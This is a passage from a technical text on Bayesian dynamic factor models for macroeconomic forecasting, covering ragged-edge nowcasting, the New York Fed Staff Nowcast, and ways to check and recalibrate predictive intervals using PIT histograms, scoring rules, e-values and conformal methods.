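Koop and Korobilis's index also lets the set of financial series change over time. Four series are always in the FAVAR and 16 others are optional, which gives 65,536 models, each with its own factor. The method weights each model by how well it has recently forecast the macroeconomic series. Running all the models takes about as long as estimating one factor model by simulation. The table gives root mean squared errors for 1974–2012 relative to a VAR without financial data, with α at 0.95 in the rows that average across models.

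| Model | Inflation, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | GDP, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Interest rate, 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, constant coefficients | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Averaged, changing VAR | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Averaged, changing VAR and loadings | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| All 20 series, changing VAR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

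Letting the VAR coefficients change over time cut forecast errors by a few points, but letting the 80 loadings change as well raised errors by more than that. The largest improvement came from averaging, since the model with all 20 series was no better than the VAR with none of them.

The weights on several housing series rose before the financial crisis. A measure of mortgage-backed securities gained weight throughout the 1990s and peaked during the crisis, then dropped sharply in early 2009, as did an index of home loan performance. The commercial paper spread was unimportant for most of the sample but reached a weight of one in 2009. Koop and Korobilis chose the 20 series after the crisis, a form of hindsight they criticise in other indexes, so the apparent early warning may partly reflect that choice. They report only point forecasts, and beyond one quarter they iterate the estimated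 VAR forward instead of simulating, so their results don't show how wide the intervals would be at longer horizons.

Koop's 2013 comparison on 25 US series is consistent with the table: VARs with changing variances and constant coefficients forecast about as well as VARs of the same size in which both changed. For a DFM with a few factors, it is sensible to add stochastic volatility first, then an outlier term if the sample includes 2020. Changing coefficients are worth trying in the small VAR for the factors, but with a hundred series, the loadings should probably stay constant unless there is clear evidence of a break.

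## Forecasting with missing, late and mixed-frequency data

So far, every series has had a value at every date up to the forecast origin. Real panels have gaps at the end because agencies publish their figures at different times. In the US panel of Antolín-Díaz and colleagues, consumer sentiment comes out about two weeks before the month ends, car sales one day after it, employment five days after, industrial production 15 days after and exports 35 days after. GDP comes out only once a quarter, about four weeks after the quarter ends. Forecasters call this pattern of gaps the ragged edge.

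Data are also missing elsewhere. One business survey in the panel starts in 2007, whereas GDP goes back to 1947. *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that the US government shutdown of late 2025 left many gaps in consumer price changes for October and November. Using only complete months would discard the most recent information, which matters most for a nowcast, a forecast of the current or just-ended period made before its official figure appears.

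### How the filter skips a missing value

The state-space form needs almost no change to handle missing values. At each date, the Kalman filter updates its prediction of the factor using only the series observed at that date, so the formula given earlier for the factor's variance after the update sums over only those series.

In the earlier example, with ten series, loadings of 0.5, idiosyncratic variances of one and a factor coefficient of 0.8, the factor's variance is 1.19 before the filter uses the month's data. It falls to 0.30 if all ten series are observed and to 0.63 if three are, and it stays at 1.19 if none are. If the next month is also blank, the variance rises to 1.76, and over a long run of blank months it approaches 2.78, the factor's unconditional variance. Forecasting treats every series as missing, so the same algorithm works for past, present and future months.

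This treatment assumes that the reason a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself. The assumption holds for gaps caused by publication calendars, but it fails when a company stops answering a survey because its sales have collapsed.

Gaps complicate the rest of the Gibbs sampler when the idiosyncratic components are autocorrelated, because subtracting ρᵢ yᵢ(t−1) requires the previous value. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues therefore draw the missing values as well. Given the factor, their sampler fills the gaps in each series separately, a step that can run in parallel, and then draws the factor from the completed panel. The filled-in values vary from sweep to sweep, so the intervals reflect the uncertainty about them.

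### Linking quarterly and monthly growth

Quarterly GDP becomes a missing-data problem if the model treats it as a monthly series that nobody observes. Roberto Mariano and Yasutomo Murasawa derived the link in 2003. Let x(t) be the unobserved growth of GDP in month t. The log of a quarter's GDP is approximately the average of three monthly logs plus a constant. Subtracting the same average for the previous quarter gives, for a quarter that ends in month t,

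```
quarterly growth = ⅓ x(t) + ⅔ x(t−1) + x(t−2) + ⅔ x(t−3) + ⅓ x(t−4)
```

Steady growth of 0.2 percent a month gives quarterly growth of 0.6 percent. A single jump of 0.3 percent in the first month raises quarterly growth by 0.3 percentage points, because it lifts the level in all three months, whereas the same jump in the third month adds only 0.1 points. A third of the weight is on monthly growth in the previous quarter, so part of a quarter's growth is already determined when it begins.

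The equation is the model's measurement equation for GDP, which is observed every third month and missing in the other two. The state vector must include five months of the factors and of GDP's idiosyncratic component.

### One quarter's nowcast, release by release

Suppose a monthly factor follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and shock variance 1, and was zero throughout the previous quarter. A survey equals the factor plus noise with variance 1. Employment, in suitable units, equals the factor plus noise with variance 0.5. GDP growth at an annual rate is 2 + f₁ + ⅔f₂ + ⅓f₃ plus an idiosyncratic part with variance 1, where f₁ to f₃ are the factor's values in the quarter's three months. The forecaster knows all the parameters. The table shows how the nowcast of GDP growth changes as the figures arrive.

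| Release | Predicted | Published | Surprise | Weight | Nowcast | 68% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | – | 2.00 | ± 2.23 |
| Survey, month 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.87 | 1.13 | ± 1.86 |
| Employment, month 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.56 | ± 1.65 |
| Survey, month 2 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.86 | ± 1.40 |
| Employment, month 2 | 0.07 | −0.43 | −0.50 | 0.57 | 1.57 | ± 1.27 |
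| Survey, month 3 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.70 | ± 1.22 |

Each change in the nowcast is the surprise times its weight. The surprise, which forecasters call news, is the published figure minus the model's prediction. The first employment figure was average, but it raised the nowcast because the weak survey had pulled the model's prediction below average. The weight is the covariance between GDP growth and the surprise, divided by the variance of the surprise. Surveys late in the quarter have less weight, mainly because growth in the third month counts a third as much toward quarterly GDP growth as growth in the first.

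The weights also depend on the order of publication, so some of the influence of surveys comes from being published early. If the first employment figure came out before the survey, its weight would be 1.16 and the survey's would fall from 0.87 to 0.44.

In this example the widths of the intervals don't depend on the published figures, so the forecaster could have computed them before the quarter began. Even if the factor were known exactly, the interval would still be about ± 1 because of GDP's idiosyncratic part. In a model with stochastic volatility, an interval can widen after a release. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues note that large errors in many series raise the estimated volatility of the factor, which can outweigh the information in the new figures.

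Real nowcasts change for other reasons too. O’Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, split the change between two dates into three parts, where θ stands for the parameter estimates:

```
new releases    E( y | old data + releases, old θ )  −  E( y | old data, old θ )
data revisions  E( y | all new data, old θ )         −  E( y | old data + releases, old θ )
new parameters  E( y | all new data, new θ )         −  E( y | all new data, old θ )
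```

The New York Fed publishes a weekly breakdown of this sort with its Staff Nowcast of GDP growth. In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) attribute 21 percent of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019 to surveys, 14 percent to labour data, 9 percent to revisions to old data and 6 percent to new parameters. In 2021–2022 the nowcast moved more than five times as much, and the share due to new parameters, which includes changes in what the model treats as an outlier, rose to 19 percent.

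### Revisions that the interval leaves out

The intervals in the table cover a figure that nobody has published yet. Agencies also revise figures after publishing them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis issues an advance estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter, a third estimate two months later, and further revisions in the following years. Most nowcasting models, including the two described below, do not model these revisions. They treat the latest published value as exact, and the idiosyncratic component absorbs measurement error only on average, even though the newest figures are the most likely to change.

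For 2006 to 2019, Almuzara and colleagues found that the last nowcast before the advance estimate of GDP growth had a mean squared error of 1.3 against that estimate and 2.1 against the third estimate. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, a 68 percent interval with the right width for the advance estimate would contain the third estimate only 57 percent of the time. The official estimate of growth for the fourth quarter of 2008 went from −3.8 to −6.3 percent in two months. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that by the end of a quarter the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters was closer to the latest GDP data than the advance estimate was.

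A forecaster should therefore decide which official figure the interval is for. A simple way to cover a later figure is to add a randomly chosen past revision to each simulated value, which assumes that revisions are unrelated to the nowcast's error. Antolín-Díaz and colleagues evaluated their model against the third estimate and found that all their models did better against earlier estimates. They suggested modelling revisions explicitly when the target is the first release.

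### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

The New York Fed launched its nowcast in 2016, suspended it in September 2021 because the pandemic had disrupted the estimates, and relaunched it with a new Bayesian model in September 2023. The model uses 35 series starting in 1985, three of them quarterly. Every series loads on a global factor. Subsets also load on factors for surveys, labour and nominal variables, and on a COVID factor active only from March to September 2020. GDP also has a slowly changing long-run trend. The factors follow a VAR with four lags, and all the shocks have stochastic volatility and occasional outliers. The staff re-estimate the parameters at the start of each quarter and update the nowcast every Friday.

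The published bands have nominal probabilities of 50 and 68 percent. GDP's idiosyncratic component is part of the state, so each posterior draw of the state implies a value for GDP growth. The spread of those values combines uncertainty about the parameters, the factors and the missing figures. The legacy model had no posterior and gave only point estimates.

Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the forecasts the new model would have produced each week since 2006, using the data available at the time. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points of annualised growth.

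| Model and period | Official figure | 2 months before advance estimate | 1 month | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, 2006–2019 | Advance | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Legacy, 2006–2019 | Advance | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Current, 2006–2019 | Third | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Legacy, 2006–2019 | Third | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Current, late 2020 to early 2023 | Advance | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the new features helped only slightly. After it, errors more than doubled, and an extra month of data no longer reduced them. The later period has only ten quarters, and the first quarter of 2022 contributed about two fifths of its squared error on the last day. The nowcast for that quarter was 4.1 percent, and the advance estimate was −1.4 percent.

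The bands look about right for normal times. For the third quarter of 2009, the 68 percent band narrowed from 4.6 points to 2.6, or ±1.3, which is close to the typical error. In 2020 the bands were far too narrow. The nowcast for the second quarter fell to −143.1 percent in early May, after the April employment figures, and ended near −36 with a 68 percent band 2.8 points wide. The advance estimate was −32.9. For the third quarter, the final nowcast was 24.9 with a band 2.7 points wide, and the advance estimate was 33.1, a difference of six times the band's half-width.

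Almuzara and colleagues present the tight bands as a sign that the model performed well, but bands that tight are hard to reconcile with real uncertainty about the parameters. With GDP growth some 38 percentage points below its trend, a 5 percent error in its estimated response to the factors would move the nowcast by almost 2 percentage points. The reconstruction also benefited from a COVID factor that nobody would have specified in April 2020.

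O'Keeffe and Petrova extended the test to the end of 2024 and found that the model overestimates growth on average. They also pointed out that a DFM does not impose the accounting identity that makes GDP the sum of its components, so the Staff Nowcast model gives unexpectedly high imports a positive weight, although imports enter GDP with a minus sign. Their alternative removes GDP from the model, nowcasts consumption, investment, government spending, exports, imports and inventories jointly, and computes GDP from them within each posterior draw. This reduced root mean squared errors by about 15 percent. They also report a 20 percent better log score, but that figure is hard to interpret because a percentage change in a log score depends on the units of the data.

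The two models diverged in the first quarter of 2025, when companies were importing heavily ahead of tariffs. On April 18 the Staff Nowcast was 2.58 percent and the component model's was −3.16 percent. Surprises in January's consumption data had cut the component nowcast by 1.84 points, and surprises in January's import data had cut it by 2.01 points. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth at −0.3 percent in its advance estimate, so both nowcasts were off by almost 2.9 points, in opposite directions. Stockpiled imports should also show up in inventories, but the component model had no first-quarter figure for inventories. Without the import surprises for December and January, its nowcast would have been −0.79 percent.

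Later results are too few to judge the model. The New York Fed's *The Aggregate* (2025) reports that on December 12, 2025, the Staff Nowcast of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 1.8 percent, up 0.1 points after surprises in exports and job openings. The first official figure was 1.4 percent, according to The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Slows in Q4, but Early Q1 Data Signals a Rebound* (2026). The two figures were close partly by luck, because the shutdown had cut government spending enough to take 0.9 points off growth, and the model has no separate series for it. The nowcast was still in use in late October 2026, when Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) plotted it beside several others.

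### Which features improve the density

Antolín-Díaz and colleagues offer better evidence on what a nowcasting model needs, because they compare versions that differ by a few features. Their full model uses a single factor for 29 series on US real activity. Each series responds to the factor's values this month and last month, and can have fat-tailed outliers in its level. Long-run growth and volatility can both change over time. They re-estimated the model for every day from 2000 to 2019, using the data available that day. The table gives root mean squared errors and average log scores for GDP growth.

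| Model | Error, start of quarter | Middle | Just before advance estimate | Log score, start of quarter | Middle | Just before advance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DFM | 2.57 | 2.09 | 1.96 | −2.37 | −2.18 | −2.13 |
| With changing trend and volatility | 2.42 | 2.03 | 1.79 | −2.21 | −2.07 | −1.95 |
| Full model | 2.14 | 1.66 | 1.48 | −2.09 | −1.89 | −1.80 |
| New York Fed legacy model | 2.36 | 1.98 | 1.60 | −2.28 | −2.08 | −1.87 |

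Just before the advance estimate, the full model's log score is 0.33 above the basic model's, so it gave the outcome a density about 39 percent higher in a typical quarter. The changing trend and volatility account for a little over half of that gain, and the lagged responses and fat tails account for the rest. For point forecasts, they account for almost two thirds of the gain. The comparison doesn't separate trend from volatility, or lags from fat tails. The New York Fed row starts in 2002, and its densities come from resampling past forecast errors, so it can't be used to judge the current model's bands.

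The basic model's intervals were too wide. About 26 of 80 quarters should have fallen outside the 68 percent intervals it produced just before the advance estimate, but only 17 did. The full model had 27 quarters outside its intervals. Constant volatility explains much of the basic model's excess width, as in the earlier example of GDP growth after 1984.

Lagged responses change the weights on the releases. Car sales and housing starts jump when the factor rises and then reverse within months, whereas business surveys build up slowly. A model without lags fits the surveys and gives the other series little weight. In the basic model, a typical surprise in a survey moved the GDP nowcast by 0.30 points, while one in a hard indicator such as car sales moved it by 0.04. In the full model, they moved it by 0.24 and 0.16. These results suggest that misspecification contributed to the influence of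 surveys, which earlier researchers had attributed to their early publication.

Fat tails make the weight depend on the size of the surprise. For a series with loading λ, factor variance P and outlier scale σₒ², the weight on a surprise s in the same month's factor is

```
weight = λP / ( λ²P + σ² + ψσₒ² )        ψ = ( s²/σₒ² + ν ) / ( ν + 1 )
```

where ν is the degrees of freedom of the Student's t distribution. With λ = 0.5, P = 1.19, ν = 4 and both σ² and σₒ² at 0.5, a surprise of 1 raises the factor by 0.43, a surprise of 3 raises it by 0.60, and a surprise of 6 raises it by only 0.43 again. Without outliers and with a noise variance of 1, the last would raise it by 2.75. The model discounts a huge jump in car sales as a probable one-off, without anyone having to delete it by hand.

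The full model did about as well as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and better than 80 percent of its individual members. It also handled the 2020 data without manual corrections, although Antolín-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that its GDP nowcasts for the second and third quarters of that year had limited accuracy.

Choosing which series to use seems to matter less than these features. Hauber (2022), in *Essays in Bayesian Macroeconometrics and Forecasting*, tested priors that push many loadings almost to zero in real-time factor models of US and German GDP, each with more than 100 series. These priors improved point and density nowcasts only slightly compared with ordinary normal priors.

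## Checking whether the predictive intervals are right

Faults in a model can make its predictive intervals wrong, so forecasters have to check the intervals against outcomes. They usually do this by reconstructing the forecasts the model would have made at many past dates and comparing them with what happened.

### Replaying the past

At each past forecast origin, the forecaster takes four steps:

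1. Load the data as they stood on that date.
2. Redo the whole analysis on them, including the transformations, the standardisation, the choice of factors and the posterior sampling.
3. Simulate the future and store the draws for every series and horizon, along with the mean and variance of the forecast given each posterior draw.
4. Compare the stored forecast with the outcome.

The first step requires an archive of data as they stood at past dates, such as the snapshots of US series that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes. Amisano and Geweke used revised figures instead, a common compromise. Hindsight enters most easily in the second step, for example when a forecaster chooses three factors after seeing the full sample and then tests a three-factor model on that same sample.

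### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Suppose a model has produced 40 one-quarter-ahead 90 percent intervals over ten years. If the intervals are right and the misses are independent, the number of misses has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 1.9. Seven misses would mean coverage of 82.5 percent, but a model with correct intervals would have seven or more about 10 percent of the time. A forecaster who rejects the model only at eight or more misses has a 4 percent chance of rejecting one with correct intervals, and a 44 percent chance of keeping one whose true coverage is 80 percent.

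Estimates of coverage are even less precise at longer horizons. Year-ahead forecasts from 40 successive quarters span only about ten separate years, so the standard deviation of the coverage rate can be as high as 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for 40 independent forecasts.

Intervals can have the right coverage even if their misses cluster in time. Suppose the 40 intervals have exactly four misses, all in successive quarters of one crisis. Coverage is exactly the intended 90 percent, but a miss follows a miss three times out of four and follows a hit once in 35. A likelihood-ratio test of independence compares these two rates. Here its statistic is 12.2, above the 5 percent critical value of 3.8, so the test rejects independence. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) reports this pattern in VARs with changing coefficients and volatility,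 whose intervals for interest rates often failed the independence test although their coverage looked accurate.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole predictive distribution, whereas coverage tests one interval at a time. The PIT is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one observed. If 1,300 of 10,000 simulated values lie below the actual figure, the PIT is 0.13. For a more precise value, the forecaster can average the normal distributions with the stored means mₛ and variances Vₛ, as was done to estimate the ends of the intervals more precisely.

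An outcome lies inside the central 90 percent interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95. If the forecasts are right, PITs are uniformly distributed, so each tenth of the range from 0 to 1 should hold a tenth of them. The table shows how these shares change when the forecast is normal but wrong.

| Forecast distribution | PITs below 0.1 | PITs from 0.45 to 0.55 | PITs above 0.9 | Coverage of 90% interval |
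|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 15% | 8% | 15% | 81% |
| Standard deviation 25% too large | 5% | 12% | 5% | 96% |
| Mean half a standard deviation too low | 4% | 9% | 22% | 86% |

A histogram of the PITs is U-shaped when the intervals are too narrow and humped when they are too wide. It slopes upward when the forecasts are too low and downward when they are too high. With 40 outcomes and ten bars, the expected count in each bar is four, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so even correct predictive distributions give a ragged histogram. Four or five bars are enough for a record that short.

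Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that the PIT histogram for a whole year can look flat even though the forecasts were wrong in both halves, because a bias in one direction can cancel a later bias in the other. If one-step-ahead forecasts are right, their PITs should also be independent of one another. For forecasts h steps ahead, PITs fewer than h dates apart can be correlated even if every forecast is right, and tests that assume independence then reject too often.

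To check a joint forecast of several series, the forecaster can reduce each simulated future to one number, such as the sum of output growth and inflation, and compute the PIT of the observed value of that number. A model with correct intervals for each series but the wrong correlation between the series would fail this check.

### Scores

A forecaster who issued the long-run distribution of GDP growth every quarter could have a flat PIT histogram, yet the forecasts would be useless. Scores also reward narrowness. Let p be the predictive density, F its distribution function, and X and X′ two independent draws from it. For an outcome y,

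```
log score    = log p(y)                          higher is better

CRPS         = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz         lower is better
             = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖            lower is better
```

Here 1[z ≥ y] equals one if z is at least y and zero otherwise. The energy score extends the CRPS to several series by replacing the absolute difference with the Euclidean distance between vectors. The forecaster should standardise the series first so that the most volatile one does not dominate the score. All three scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster who knew the true distribution could not improve the expected score by reporting another one.

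Extreme outcomes affect the log score much more than the CRPS. Suppose two normal forecasts have mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. If the outcome is zero, the narrower forecast scores better by 0.41 on the log score and 0.12 on the CRPS. If the outcome is 4, the wider forecast scores better by 4.04 and 0.28. One extreme quarter therefore offsets about ten quiet ones on the log score, but only between two and three on the CRPS. Krüger and colleagues call the choice between the two "ultimately subjective". The log score suits users who care about rare events, and the CRPS suits those who don't want one quarter of 2020 to decide the comparison.

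The joint log density is the most demanding score for forecasts of several series at once, but it can be numerically difficult to compute when there are many series. The energy score is easy to compute but responds only weakly to wrong correlations. Krüger and colleagues note that statisticians have not agreed on a multivariate score.

### Computing the scores from posterior draws

The same averaging, applied to densities, gives the log score:

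```
log score ≈ log[ (1/S) Σₛ n( y ; mₛ, Vₛ ) ]
```

where n(y; m, V) is the normal density with mean m and variance V. With stochastic volatility, mₛ and Vₛ depend on each draw's simulated volatility path.

The alternative is to simulate one outcome per draw and smooth the results with a kernel estimate, which puts a small normal curve on each simulated value and averages the curves. This works badly in the tails, where there are few simulated values. If the true predictive distribution is standard normal and the outcome is 5, the true log density is −13.4. With 10,000 simulated values, the largest is typically a little under 4, and the usual rule gives each curve a standard deviation of 0.17. The outcome is then about seven of these standard deviations from the nearest simulated value, and the estimated log density is around −30. One such quarter could reverse a ranking of models. Smoothing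 also widens the whole distribution, increasing its variance by about 3 percent in this example.

In simulations by Krüger and colleagues, averaging the predictive densities over 50 draws gave a more accurate log score than smoothing 20,000 simulated values. For the CRPS, averaging needed 150 draws to be more accurate. They also forecast US GDP growth for 74 quarters, repeating the estimation with 16 random seeds, and the scores from averaging varied least across seeds. A forecaster can therefore store a thinned sample of a few hundred or a thousand draws, if it includes the mean and variance of each draw's predictive density.

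The CRPS doesn't need a density, so simulated outcomes are an acceptable substitute when no formula exists. The expression with X and X′ compares every pair of draws, or 100 million pairs for 10,000 draws. Sorting the values X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍S₎ first gives the same answer almost at once:

```
CRPS = (2/S²) Σᵢ ( X₍ᵢ₎ − y ) ( S · 1[y < X₍ᵢ₎] − i + ½ )
```

Sorting does not work for the energy score, because vectors have no natural order. The forecaster can instead estimate the score's second term from a random sample of pairs of draws.

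### Calibration tests on a DFM and its rivals

Amisano and Geweke tested the calibration of their full Bayesian forecasts, which had beaten the plug-in forecasts. They converted each PIT to the standard normal quantile at that probability. If a model is right, the converted values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One test compared their first four moments with those of a standard normal, another checked their autocorrelation at four lags, and a joint test combined the two.

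At the 5 percent level, the joint test rejected 19 of the 21 combinations of model and series, all but hours worked in the DFM and in the VAR in growth rates. The federal funds rate was by far the worst series, with joint statistics of 979 for the DFM, 1,657 for the DSGE model and 4,179 for the VAR. The largest statistic for any other series was 108, and the 5 percent critical value is about 15.5. The tests reject a little too often because they don't account for parameter estimation, so the marginal rejections are weak evidence, but this could not explain the results for the federal funds rate.

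The predictive distributions were wrong mainly in the tails. The fourth moment, which measures how often extreme values occur, contributed more to the rejections than the first, which measures bias. The DFM's converted PITs had significant autocorrelation for only two series, investment and the federal funds rate. For the federal funds rate, most of the failures came before 1985. The models were estimated on the calm rates of the 1950s and 1960s and did not predict the large moves that followed. For consumption, they did not predict the sharp falls in recessions.

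Ignoring fat tails distorts a 99 percent interval much more than a 90 percent interval. Suppose shocks follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, but the model uses a normal distribution with the correct variance. The 90 percent interval then contains 91 percent of outcomes. The 99 percent interval misses 2.1 percent of outcomes, twice as many as it should, and outcomes more than four standard deviations from the mean are over 50 times as frequent as the model implies. Over 184 quarters, doubling the miss rate of a 99 percent interval adds only about two misses, so a coverage check alone would be unlikely to reveal the problem. A model whose 99 percent interval is used for risk management should therefore have fat tails, whatever its measured coverage.

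For inflation, by contrast, all 184 outcomes fell inside the DFM's 99 percent intervals. The joint test still rejected the model, and before 1985 inflation tended to stay above the centre of the forecasts. Widening the intervals in response to the rejection would not correct that tendency.

### Checking the same model repeatedly

Central banks check their models whenever new data arrive, and ordinary tests don't account for repeated checking. A 5 percent test has a 5 percent false alarm rate if the forecaster runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the forecaster runs it on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 percent, and it keeps rising with further checks.

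Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use a test that Arnold and colleagues built from e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one if the forecasts are calibrated. The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on each new PIT. Before each bet, the method fits a beta distribution to the earlier PITs, and the money is then multiplied by that distribution's density at the new PIT u:

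```
E(t) = u^(a−1) · (1−u)^(b−1) / B(a, b)        a and b fitted to earlier PITs
e(t) = E(1) · E(2) · … · E(t)
```

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. If earlier PITs suggest a U shape with a = b = 0.7, a new PIT of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.71 and a PIT of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.80. If the PITs are uniform, the expected multiplier is one whatever the fitted distribution. The probability that the money ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent, however often the forecaster checks.

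When forecasts are made h months ahead, neighbouring PITs can be dependent, so the forecaster places h separate bets, each on every h-th PIT. The forecaster averages the highest amounts the bets have reached, and rejects calibration at the 1 percent level when that average reaches 100 × e × ln(h), where e is Euler's number. The test loses power at long horizons because each bet has fewer data and the threshold rises, from about 300 at three months to about 675 at twelve.

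Grob and colleagues forecast annual inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, re-estimating every model each month on data from 2025 vintages. The table shows the highest e-value each model reached for one-month-ahead forecasts. A value above 100 means that calibration is rejected.

| Model | United States, from 1986 | Euro area, from 2010 | Switzerland, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
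| No change, normal errors | 1,870 | 1,210 | 2 |
| Autoregression in monthly changes | 18,200 | 200 | 1 |
| Mean of the last 20 months | 2 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Last 20 values as the distribution | 57 | 1 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Bayesian VARs, three priors | 2 × 10²² to 6 × 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10²⁹ | 200 to 20,000 |
| DFM | 97,000 | 2 × 10⁷ | 1 |
| Distributional random forest | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 113 | 10⁷ |

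The timing of the evidence against calibration is more useful than its overall strength. The DFM's US forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, when most of the evidence against them accumulated, and too narrow in the early 2000s. These errors largely offset each other over the full sample, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject uniformity at the 5 percent level. (The paper's table gives the p-value as 0.097 and the text as 0.97.) For the euro area, the DFM's forecasts looked well calibrated until late 2022 but were much too narrow during the inflation surge that followed. The Bayesian VARs failed most clearly in the 2008–09 crisis in the United States and in 2021–22 in the euro area.

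Grob and colleagues conclude that the no-change forecast and the autoregression were surprisingly well calibrated. That holds for Switzerland, but in the United States and the euro area both fail the paper's own threshold one month ahead.

A low e-value is also weak evidence that a model is right. In the euro area, 46 percent of outcomes fell outside the range of the last 20 values or at its edge, against the 10 percent expected, yet the e-value for that forecast never rose above 1. The e-value grows only when new errors resemble the earlier ones, and it shrinks when the errors change direction.

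Grob and colleagues estimate the DFM in this study by maximum likelihood, not Bayesian methods, and issue normal plug-in forecasts. To get the variance of inflation several months ahead, they add up the variances of the monthly changes, which treats the forecast errors for successive months as independent. If 40 percent of each change in inflation carries over to the next month, this understates the standard deviation at 12 months by almost a third, and a 90 percent interval would contain only 74 percent of outcomes even if the model were otherwise correct. Drawing whole paths from the posterior avoids this mistake.

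The Bayesian VARs use the same addition, so their results at longer horizons are not a fair test of intervals from posterior draws. At 12 months in the euro area, 9 to 10 percent of their PITs were exactly 0 or 1. A computer rounds the PIT of a normal forecast to 1 only when the outcome is at least about eight standard deviations above the mean. The addition does not affect forecasts one month ahead, so the rejections there are evidence against the models themselves, which have constant variances.

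### Repairing the intervals

The pattern of the failures suggests which part of the model to change. Misses that cluster in time suggest adding stochastic volatility, and isolated extreme misses suggest adding fat tails or an outlier term. A sloping PIT histogram suggests that the predictive mean is wrong, perhaps because long-run growth has changed. Changing the model should be tried first because it corrects the joint distribution as well as the separate intervals.

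The forecaster can also leave the model alone and adjust its output. If 5 percent of past PITs fell below 0.02, the 2nd percentile of the simulated values is a better lower end for a 90 percent interval than the 5th. Conformal prediction turns this idea into a method with a guarantee. From n past forecasts with means mᵢ and standard deviations sᵢ, it computes

```
Sᵢ = |yᵢ − mᵢ| / sᵢ
q  = the k-th smallest Sᵢ,  where k = (n+1)(1−α) rounded up
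new interval = m ± q · s
```

With 40 past forecasts and α = 0.1, q is the 37th smallest scaled error. If q is 2.0, the new interval is 22 percent wider than one based on the normal distribution. If the past and future scaled errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new interval contains the outcome with at least 90 percent probability, even if the model is badly wrong. A 99 percent interval requires at least 99 past errors, or almost 25 years of quarterly forecasts.

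Economic data violate exchangeability. After a long calm period, the past errors are too small for the next crisis, and the method produces intervals that are too narrow just when they matter. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the target after each outcome:

```
α(t+1) = α(t) + γ ( α − miss(t) )        miss(t) = 1 after a miss, 0 otherwise
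```

With γ = 0.05, a miss at the 90 percent level raises the level of the next interval to 94.5 percent, and each hit lowers it by half a percentage point. The long-run miss rate then converges to 10 percent for any sequence of data. This is much weaker than coverage at each date, since years of intervals that are too wide can offset a crisis in which they were too narrow. After T forecasts, the actual and intended miss rates differ by at most 0.95/(0.05 × T). This bound is 4.75 percentage points after 400 forecasts, but 47.5 points after 40, which is too loose to be useful.

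*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) combines this feedback with weights that count past errors more if they are recent or come from periods that resemble the present. Across 48 macroeconomic and financial series, the lowest coverage on any series was 80.7 percent for this method and 75.0 percent for a rival with narrower intervals. The weights accounted for only a small part of the greater reliability, so simple feedback is probably the better place to start. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If weights fall by 5 percent a quarter, even an endless record is equivalent to only 39 equally weighted errors.

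Conformal intervals cover one series and one horizon at a time. To preserve the dependence across series and horizons, the forecaster can replace each simulated value with the value of the same rank in the adjusted distribution, so that a path with high inflation and low output still has both. A quarterly macroeconomic panel rarely has enough past errors to estimate more than one widening factor per horizon. Monthly or weekly forecasts provide many more past errors for recalibration.

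## How the forecasts compare with vector autoregressions and economic models

A DFM can pass every calibration test and still forecast worse than a simpler model. A fair comparison uses the same data, forecast origins, horizons and scores for every model. If one model uses extra series, its better forecasts may come from the data rather than its structure. The models should also handle parameter uncertainty and volatility the same way, because a plug-in forecast with constant variances is at a disadvantage against a Bayesian one with stochastic volatility. The comparison should include a simple benchmark, such as an autoregression or a random walk with drift, because two elaborate models can differ greatly in accuracy and both still forecast worse than the benchmark.

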